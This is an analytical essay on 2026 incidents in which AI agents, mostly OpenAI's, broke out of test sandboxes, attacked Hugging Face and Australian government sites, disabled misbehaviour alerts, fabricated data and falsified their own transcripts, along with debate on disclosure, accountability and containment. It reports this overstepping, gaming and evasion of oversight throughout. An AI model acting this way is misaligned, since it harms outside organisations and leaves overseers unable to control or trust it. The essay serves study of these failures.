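The late warning was a separate failure, and entirely OpenAI's. The company discovered the activity in mid-August and told the Australians in September, by email to a public mailbox. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint that officials heard almost three months after the event. The delay didn't cause the intrusion, but for several weeks after OpenAI knew, the agency couldn't replace the stolen credentials because it didn't know an outsider had taken them. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and says that it should have handled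 its response better.

### Six smaller cases

The six incidents OpenAI disclosed on 16 September mostly did little harm to outsiders, but they show a wider range of behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them one by one.

Two incidents concern the summaries that models write for themselves during long tasks. An unreleased model related to Astra added instructions to its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing historical data.

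In a third case, a model searched public code for exposed access keys while looking for earnings figures, then fabricated the figures when it couldn't get them. In a fourth, a model put files on a public hosting site so it would have something to cite. In a fifth, a group of agents used public hosting to share a workbook, despite instructions to use only local files. The remaining case is a message board on OpenAI's internal package service. It is apparently the same board that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, so it isn't really a new incident.

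Better isolation would have stopped the uploads, but it would not have stopped a model from hiding its mistakes in its own notes, which it can do without leaving the sandbox. The hidden mistakes are among the year's clearest AI-specific failures, though also among the least harmful.

In October OpenAI disclosed another internal case, in which agents working on two coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system for detecting misbehaviour by the company's models. OpenAI said it did not yet "have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). It listed no outside victims, but the case makes it harder to separate a model from the company's precautions, since the agents interfered with one of them.

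### How often models overstep

We can't tell from a list of incidents how common such behaviour is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has produced something closer to a rate. It carried out 122 runs with internet access but without classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent).

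That does not mean that 8 per cent of ordinary sessions go wrong, because customers normally have the classifiers on and most of them set quite different tasks. The sample is also small, so even under the same conditions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 14 per cent, assuming the runs were independent.

The figure is more useful to someone planning a test. A developer starting a thousand similar runs should expect dozens to include an unsanctioned action. After that result, a developer would struggle to call such an action in a test unforeseeable. The 19 actions also came from only 10 runs, which suggests that a model that has overstepped once may well do so again in the same run.

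By comparison, Anthropic's three intrusions in 141,006 runs work out at about one in 47,000. The two figures don't conflict, because AISI counted unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic reported break-ins at real organisations that it found in a review months later. Anyone who quotes a rate of misbehaviour should say which kind of behaviour it covers and how thorough the search was.

The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). They include sandbox escapes, faked results and attempts to cover tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR collected cases and did not estimate how often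 such incidents occur.

The number depends on what four companies had noticed and were willing to share, so it is weak evidence of which company's models are worst. Its date matters more, because all four companies had taken part in a study of sandbox escapes about two months before the Hugging Face break-in and therefore knew that agents could behave like this.

### What the public gets to hear

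Most of these cases became public because a company chose to disclose them. But the Australian government announced the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI apologized the following week, according to Smalley and Greig. Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective exposed the German wiki episode. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

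The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. The company was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack at the time, which may explain its silence but also made the information more relevant.

Even voluntary reports arrive late. OpenAI says it discovered several of its six cases on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The public learned of them nearly four months later. The oldest event happened in October 2025. OpenAI also warns that its reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

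OpenAI accounts for most of the rows in the table above. This may be because its models or its containment are worse than other companies', or because it has searched its records more thoroughly under more pressure. A developer that never reviews its old evaluations will have no such incidents on record, and Anthropic found its own three break-ins only after OpenAI's trouble gave it a reason to look.

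### From security issue to misalignment

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue", because it involved the compromise of a platform. It now says the intrusion was driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

An incident's classification affects who handles it. The takeover of the package service on 5 July went to security responders, whose leaders didn't know about the agents' message board. Under the company's new procedure, suspected misalignment goes to its safety and alignment teams, which are more likely to understand the significance of such a board but less likely to know how to secure a network.

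How an incident is classified also affects what the company repairs. In early July OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its evaluations. That is a reasonable response to an intruder who has left, but this intruder was a type of model that OpenAI was about to run again. By August the company had paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

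The difference is perhaps greatest in who gets told. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. In July OpenAI told the maker of the package service about a flaw the day after discovering the takeover. It had no comparable procedure for misbehaving models until September 2026. Before the summer's incidents it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", in its own words, and communicated it in research publications, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. Research publications are too slow to help a government agency that needs to change its passwords within days.

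The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web observes that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit cleanly into either category.

The label can also influence who gets blamed. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to how AI companies describe the Hugging Face incident. They warn that investigators who focus on model behaviour, and neglect the environment's design and management's decisions, risk helping the company defend itself. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are among those now investigating.

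The warning is fair, because talk of rogue agents does draw attention away from the person who approved the restart. But calling the incident misalignment has not been simply convenient for OpenAI, because that label came with a pause in training, while the security label allowed the company to repair the service and carry on. The misalignment label shouldn't excuse OpenAI either, since it trained the models and rewarded some of the habits that led to the attack.

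OpenAI no longer attributes the incidents to a single cause. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that they resulted both from security controls that were not sufficient to catch the behaviour and from models that improved faster than the company had expected. The second cause is also partly about the company's decisions, because a developer that has underestimated its models can wait to run them until its precautions have caught up.

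Public registers may sort events differently again. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps one such register. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classes the closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team as an "AI Hazard" rather than an "AI Incident" because no harm has followed so far. Software generated that classification. Closing a team is a management decision, so a regulator would be wrong to count such entries as evidence about how models behave.

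### Six and twelve business days

OpenAI's reporting procedure, set out in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is voluntary. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

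| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | No fixed timetable |

OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the third track. The Medicare break-in presumably would have too. The company has therefore set firm targets only for the cases that mostly concern itself, not for those in which outsiders have the most to lose.

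Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because an early report may reveal a flaw that others can still exploit. OpenAI also says that security and legal obligations can keep it from releasing details. These reasons hardly justify a delay in telling the victim. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete. If the framework had required this, with a deadline for privately warning any affected organisation, it would have addressed the worst part of OpenAI's conduct towards Australia.

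Only OpenAI employees decide whether to publish. An employee whose colleagues overrule a request to disclose can appeal to senior leaders, but senior leaders had kept quiet about the wiki. To its credit, the company says that it favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Until it has one, a company that misses its own target risks only embarrassment.

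### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let outsiders look into the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was originally planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data.

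OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. So the researchers couldn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether the new ones would be.

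Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 full transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. This diagnosis is more specific than "cheating" and could matter to whoever has to correct the training.

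The evidence had weaknesses. Because there was so much material, the researchers used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not run the other, an internal prototype, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Some agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, apparently to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications like this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked.

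OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers state that they disclosed any other cuts that were important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, for the work.

Critics have refused to call this independent because OpenAI controlled the scope, access and redactions, and can decide whether to invite the same people again. The researchers partly concede the point about future access, writing that the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they softened a finding. But readers can't check that, and investigators shouldn't have to consider whether a finding will hurt their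 chances of being invited back.

The scope poses a bigger problem for classification than the redactions do. A team that is allowed to examine the agents but not the company's decisions can find only AI-specific failures, however honest and skilful it is. Advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company, helped on the security side, but they were working with OpenAI to validate its own understanding. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents behaved but relies mainly on OpenAI's account of how its staff behaved.

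### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

A few weeks earlier, soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, METR had proposed a much more thorough approach. Developers would keep systematic records of misbehaviour by agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

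According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including any training run that had reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would remove it.

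Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing how the resulting model behaves. This could show that a particular part of the training had produced the behaviour, which reading transcripts cannot do, but it would be slow and expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to give the public the basic facts sooner.

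The August investigation met only part of this standard. The researchers had transcripts and staff who answered their questions, but they couldn't run the main model and weren't allowed to examine the earlier incidents in training. They could describe what the agents had done in July, but couldn't establish how the agents had come to behave that way.

Even the full proposal is mainly about models, and its central question is what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Air-accident investigators examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft. An inquiry into an AI incident would likewise have to examine the developer's decisions as well as the model to distinguish an organisational failure from an AI-specific one. The right to interview staff would help if investigators could ask about management as well as machine learning. They could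 then find out who approved the restart on 7 July and whether that person knew about the message board.

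## Were these ordinary company failures that should be judged as such?

Nguyen and colleagues argue in a November 2026 article that the Hugging Face break-in was an ordinary company failure. They want investigators to ask about a company's management before asking about its models. The article draws on a longer report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

They analyse it in terms of "AI model hazards", which they define as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable". If the failures are conventional, a state attorney general can ask who restarted the tests, what that person knew and who could have refused, without needing a theory of why a model did what it did.

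### Sixty-four days

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 64-day gap between 26 May, when a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board, and 29 July, when the company shut down the last version of the model. During that time, staff set aside an alert on 27 June, and testing restarted on 7 July. The article presents these as missed chances to stop. Axios also concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

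The 64-day count makes OpenAI look somewhat worse than it should. Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, so only 46 of the 64 days came before the break-in. OpenAI also began stopping the evaluations on 19 July and blocked them entirely the next day, which the article's chronology omits. The article lists the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, but those totals come from a board that agents started on 8 July, so the staff who handled the June alert were looking at something smaller. Still, OpenAI had three occasions to stop in the 46 days before the break-in and paused only once, for a few days.

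### The argument from management's decisions

The argument has five steps:

1. People at OpenAI chose the agents' goals, access and safeguards.
2. People at OpenAI saw warnings before the break-in.
3. Precautions that security engineers already knew would have prevented the harm.
4. The harm therefore came from decisions that people could have made differently.
5. An inquiry should start with those decisions.

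On the first step, Nguyen and colleagues accept that agents can take a long series of actions without anyone's approval, but point out that people still set the goals and the limits. They overstate one piece of evidence when they write that OpenAI admits to deliberately loosening its rules for certain workloads. OpenAI wrote that the restrictiveness of its network rules "varied by workload", because some tasks needed the web or extra software. But the company did deliberately run these tests without the safeguards that its customers' models have, so the first step holds.

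OpenAI itself provides some of the best support for the third step. It writes in its technical report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that security fundamentals are as vital as ever. Among these it lists strong authentication, separation between networks and least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. Yet OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login to the package service.

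There is a practical case for the last step, which is to begin with the company's decisions. Those decisions leave approvals, messages and witnesses, which investigators know how to obtain. Evidence about a model's motives is harder to interpret, and the company holds most of it.

Nguyen and colleagues also worry about investigations that start with the model. They think this puts the inquiry on the company's "preferred grounds", where the incident looks novel and impossible to anticipate. A company that persuades people of this has largely excused itself.

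### Could anyone have controlled the agents?

Nguyen and colleagues claim there is no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research seems to believe the opposite. He calls the incident "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely" in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behaviour but still can't.

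They are talking about different kinds of control. OpenAI could have cut every route from the sandboxes to the internet, as it did on 20 July, and there is no evidence in the record that the agents could have escaped without those routes. Hobbhahn argues that nobody can reliably train a model to stay inside its limits when it has a way out.

Some evidence from another company supports his view. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute last summer, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's review found it "very difficult to shift" the model from the attack once it had begun, even by telling the model that it was dealing with real people. So instructions alone may not be enough to control an agent, though the people running a test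 may still be able to switch it off.

But David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned this year, cites a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Whether that weakens Nguyen and colleagues' argument depends on why the switch failed. If nobody had tested it properly, this was another conventional failure.

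### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many headlines said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff answers the same question with "Not exactly" and blames human error and hubris. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who think agents act on their own are less likely to look for the humans responsible.

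In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people who use "rogue" or "loss of human control" are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". A reward function is the rule that scores a model's work during training. On her account, the agents did what their training had rewarded.

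OpenAI's investigation partly supports her. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Her account fits the July attack less well. Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Nobody had given any of the agents access to Hugging Face's servers. A faulty reward can explain how the agents acquired the habit of looking for ways around a task, but by July some had stopped working on their tasks altogether, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

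In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio argues that the models were "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash,'" because OpenAI set up the test with the safety mechanisms turned off, tasks that had no answer and a door left open. He also objects to the impression that the 1,200 agents were separate minds. He says they were mostly copies of one model and may just have been repeating the same mistake.

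That is a useful corrective to talk of agent civilisations, but Salvaggio exaggerates in saying OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms. The company left out the filters, standing instructions and automatic review it uses in its products, but it kept the sandbox and the network controls.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would like people to write about it in the dry style of an air-crash report. That would help, but even a dry report needs words for what the agents did. Nguyen and colleagues object to "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" alike, although the three words mean different things:

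- "Rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and there is little sign of either. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still takes the risk seriously.
- "Autonomous" can simply mean that nobody approved each step. That was true, and Nguyen and colleagues say as much themselves.
- "Misaligned" was accurate too, since OpenAI intended none of this, and it doesn't settle who is to blame. A garage that sends out a car with misaligned wheels can't blame the wheels.

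"Loss of control", the phrase observers used when speaking to Booth, doesn't imply that the AI has a will either, since a farmer can lose control of a fire. It would be reasonable to drop "rogue" and keep the other terms, as long as people always go on to ask what the company did.

### Safety outside the model

Nguyen and colleagues also reject the idea that AI safety is "a model property". On this point they follow the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in a 2024 essay that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences placed outside the model, such as in the filters that catch fraudulent email. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they applied similar reasoning to accidents,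 and recommended monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes of the kind engineers already use elsewhere.

The argument applies well to a hacking test. The same commands may be harmless against a practice program and illegal against another company's server, so a great deal depends on which systems the agent can access.

However, an agent often has information that the email-writing model lacks. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", so it had identified both the target and the stolen login. When a model has that much context, it matters whether the model stops. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to rely on the model as the only safeguard, but it should still be one of the safeguards.

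### Enforcement, liability or new duties

People who regard the incidents as company failures disagree about what the law should do. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for investigators and enforcers, think companies exaggerate how hard it is to say who is liable. They think deciding this starts with the conduct of whoever developed and deployed the system, and they mainly argue for enforcing the duties companies already have.

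Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also points to existing civil and criminal liability, according to Tom's Hardware. He called the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "distraction". Amodei had proposed slowing frontier development. Yet Huang also said that if AI experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", which would be a harsher remedy than most regulators have in mind.

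Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants the law to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. A company would have to pay for the harm its AI caused, no matter how careful it had been. Victims could therefore be compensated without resolving much of the dispute about warnings and precautions. The rule would apply whether the fault lay in the computer network or the model.

Robinson blames OpenAI's safety culture, saying the company fixes problems only after they emerge. He recommends learning from nuclear engineering and aviation but, according to Tom's Hardware, didn't discuss regulation. The Breakthrough Journal essay says the necessary measures will probably be "less sweeping or novel" than either people who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose.

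Someone can agree with Nguyen and colleagues about the cause and want either more regulation or none, depending on whether they think existing duties are strong enough to make companies take precautions before anyone gets hurt. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that liability is enough. It accepts that the company should be held accountable, but argues that punishing the company afterwards does nothing to stop an agent from muting a warning or submitting a faked result. The company has to build restraints into the system before the agent acts. A law could require those restraints, and the duty would still fall on the company.

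### What could OpenAI have foreseen?

OpenAI has made a version of the plea that Nguyen and colleagues feared. In its technical report it attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three ingredients, and each had shown up inside the company before 8 July:

- **Impossible tasks.** One of these had led to the first attempt to get online, in May.
- **Persistence.** OpenAI had trained the main model to keep going.
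- **Messages between agents.** Staff had come across these in both May and June.

The combination may have been unexpected because the people who made the decisions didn't have all three facts. That would be a failure of communication within the company, which is close to what Nguyen and colleagues allege.

The flaws that let the agents out in July were previously unknown, but OpenAI had reason to expect another escape after the one in May. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that another internal model had kept trying to break out of its sandboxes, and that OpenAI had taken that model offline while working on safeguards.

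Even the choice of Hugging Face as a victim had a precedent. On 13 May an agent looking for a missing file had searched its website and used somebody's exposed login there. OpenAI had a record of this but may not have found it until it investigated. Whether a company should have foreseen an incident depends partly on whether it should have been reading its logs.

Some of the evidence that Nguyen and colleagues offer on this point is weak. They quote OpenAI's researchers, who warned at the Black Hat security conference that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents deliberately. The researchers gave that warning in August, after the break-in, so it shows what OpenAI had learned from the incident and is little evidence of what the company knew in July.

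*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) supports OpenAI better. Its researchers reproduced the agents' behaviours in their own test environments and found that today's alignment tests don't look for most of them. Tests that did would probably still have missed the behaviours, because such testing takes so much time and labour. The researchers conclude that their field is "not good at anticipating" which chains of behaviour will lead to real incidents.

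However, the same researchers also built an automated test that produced the behaviours from only a general description of each, though it needed a lot of computing power. After 26 May, somebody at OpenAI could have written such a description: agents leave each other messages and use the package service to get online. OpenAI can fairly say that the first message board was hard to predict, but that excuse is much weaker for the restart in July. A company that can't predict what its models will do also has more reason to contain them strictly.

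### Do people's choices make the model's behaviour irrelevant?

Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is true in that people built and trained the model, but it doesn't mean the model's behaviour made no difference. Some agents under the same weak containment refused to join the attack.

Models also behave differently when the same organisation tests them. Mowshowitz reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat 7.8 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent. Because the institute ran the tests, the gap cannot come from either developer's sandbox.

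About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the incident were running the internal prototype, according to Cybernetic Forests. That doesn't by itself show that the prototype was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Salvaggio doesn't say what share of all the agents in the tests were running it. If that share was also 95 per cent, the two models were equally likely to take part.

Nguyen and colleagues could reply that the differences between models come from training, which is also a management decision. They would be right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the tasks, the rewards and when to stop training, so it is responsible for the habits the model acquired.

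But the reply uses the word "conventional" too broadly. Any competent security engineer knows how to close an unnecessary network route, but nobody yet has a reliable method for training a model to give up when a task is impossible. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Investigators can start with management's decisions, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but when those decisions concern training, they will need people who understand it and will end up asking why the model behaved as it did.

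The evidence on that last question is still incomplete. *Deviant Machines* (2026) rates the incidents of 2026 by the strength of the evidence. It gives high confidence that autonomous agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, but only medium confidence in the explanation of why they did so, which it marks as "contested".

### When "security" is the convenient word

A company can also use the language of ordinary failure to protect itself. When Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions in July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic said this partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. According to *Deviant Machines*, Anthropic concluded in September that this reasoning was biased.

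The first diagnosis was more comfortable for a company that sells the model, because the company can correct a wrong network setting in an afternoon and tell its customers the problem is over. A fault in the model may also be present in the version they are using. OpenAI also classed the Hugging Face break-in as a security issue at first.

Classifying incidents as security failures can also leave some harm uncounted. OpenAI says that some misaligned behaviour "falls outside traditional security categories", and gives the example of agents posting on other people's websites, which it calls "agent spam". By late September, it had notified dozens of affected organisations about various kinds of misaligned activity, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A company that records only security breaches might never report agent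 spam.

Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to examine "the design environment" as well as management's decisions, and managers should have to explain a decision to repair the network but leave the training alone. Their position is sound if "company failure" covers the whole company, including the people who train the models. If the term comes to mean only the security team's work, the company can use it to avoid scrutiny of its training.

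The same person can make both criticisms. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of "a total lack of oversight", which is as harsh as anything in the Princeton group's article. He also thinks that better infrastructure "will not be enough" unless developers change how they train their models. An investigator who took both criticisms seriously would ask who approved the restart on 7 July and whether anyone had suggested retraining the model first.

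## Would better containment alone be enough?

If OpenAI could prevent the next break-in by repairing every fault in its networks and alarm procedures, without changing how it trains its models, lawmakers could regulate company practice and leave the models alone. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sharply criticizes OpenAI's security. He points out that when the company rebuilt its package service in July, it left unpatched an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. But he also notes that an agent got out again in September, after a summer of repairs, and reached an outside chatbot.

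People who want rules aimed at the AI systems themselves can build on that. Capable agents search for flaws in their containment and pass on what they find. As they get better at this, an unchanged sandbox that was adequate last year stops being adequate. A developer that works only on containment therefore has to keep improving it for as long as its models improve, whereas a developer whose models stay within their limits has less to contain.

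### Sandboxes and what people put in them

Engineers have long put software they distrust into sandboxes, so the contrast with ordinary security is easy to overstate. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, mentions downloads from dubious sites and says security researchers use sandboxes to watch how suspicious programs behave. However, most malware has only the techniques its author gave it, so a defender who blocks those has largely contained it. An AI agent whose request fails can read the error message, try something nobody planned, and keep doing this for days.

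The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also expects agents to probe their containers, and thinks this makes the problem more than an "operational failure". It adds that isolation can't determine what an agent may do in the places it is allowed to reach. In its example, an agent had access to a gym's booking service. The access rules covered which service the agent could call but not whose reservations it could act on, so even a perfect sandbox would have let it interfere with a stranger's booking. The Medicare break-in was partly similar, since the model's task required it to use public websites.

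Ordinary isolation products already look inadequate for the most capable models. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who tried to contain one of OpenAI's cyber models in an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. The tester had suspected the model would escape, and says that how often it escaped "removed all doubt".

A purpose-built environment should contain models better. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company rebuilt its environments as an "offline world" and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences.

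OpenAI went looking for the gaps before anyone was hurt, which can be seen as good news. But it searches with models it already has, and the model in training is usually meant to be better than those. If today's strongest model finds no gaps, that is weaker evidence about what the next one could find.

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the higher standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. The company considers it crucial that safeguards scale with its models' capabilities, and it expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models.

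In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July break-in, says focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle." She says agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants common minimum standards, enforced uniformly, so that models no longer have a motive to cheat. This is her own view, not a finding of the investigation, which did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

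Cotra's argument leaves out some of the defender's advantages. Defenders get better models too, and even a very skilled agent can't use a network connection that doesn't exist. But agents are useful largely because of their connections, and each one gives them more to examine. Cotra seems right about environments that need connections but may be too pessimistic about those that don't.

### What the agents did as a group

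Agents that share discoveries are harder to contain than the same number working alone. The fullest evidence comes from the messages and transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. To check how complete the transcripts were, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

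OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it selected most of these transcripts because they contained traces of the board. The findings therefore describe the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board and don't show how the others would have behaved if they had found it.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 20 per cent of the agents active on the board were taking part when one agent confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers. The share then rose rapidly to more than 90 per cent. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking the test's scorer or information about it, while 21 aimed to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers had no time to check the labels in detail.

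The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the result would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Nobody tested this by running the same agents without a message board.

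Wijk and colleagues say that the package service through which the agents communicated isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that each agent had its own sandbox, yet instructions that agents left in a shared store changed what other agents did. In Green's view, replacing the store with email or shared documents, and the agents under test with people's personal AI assistants, would provide the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next.

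The agents did observe some limits. One suggested on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. But many agents put enormous effort into getting around an instruction to use only the weakness assigned to them. Across all the transcripts, the researchers found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. If seven hundred employees had attacked another company for two days, at least one would almost certainly have told somebody.

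Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, so investigators cannot treat a transcript as proof of what happened. They will need a separate record that the agents cannot alter.

### Why the agents went looking

An agent that can finish its task has little reason to explore its sandbox. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's tasks (22 per cent), and these made up most of the tasks that came up on the message board in July. By OpenAI's figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

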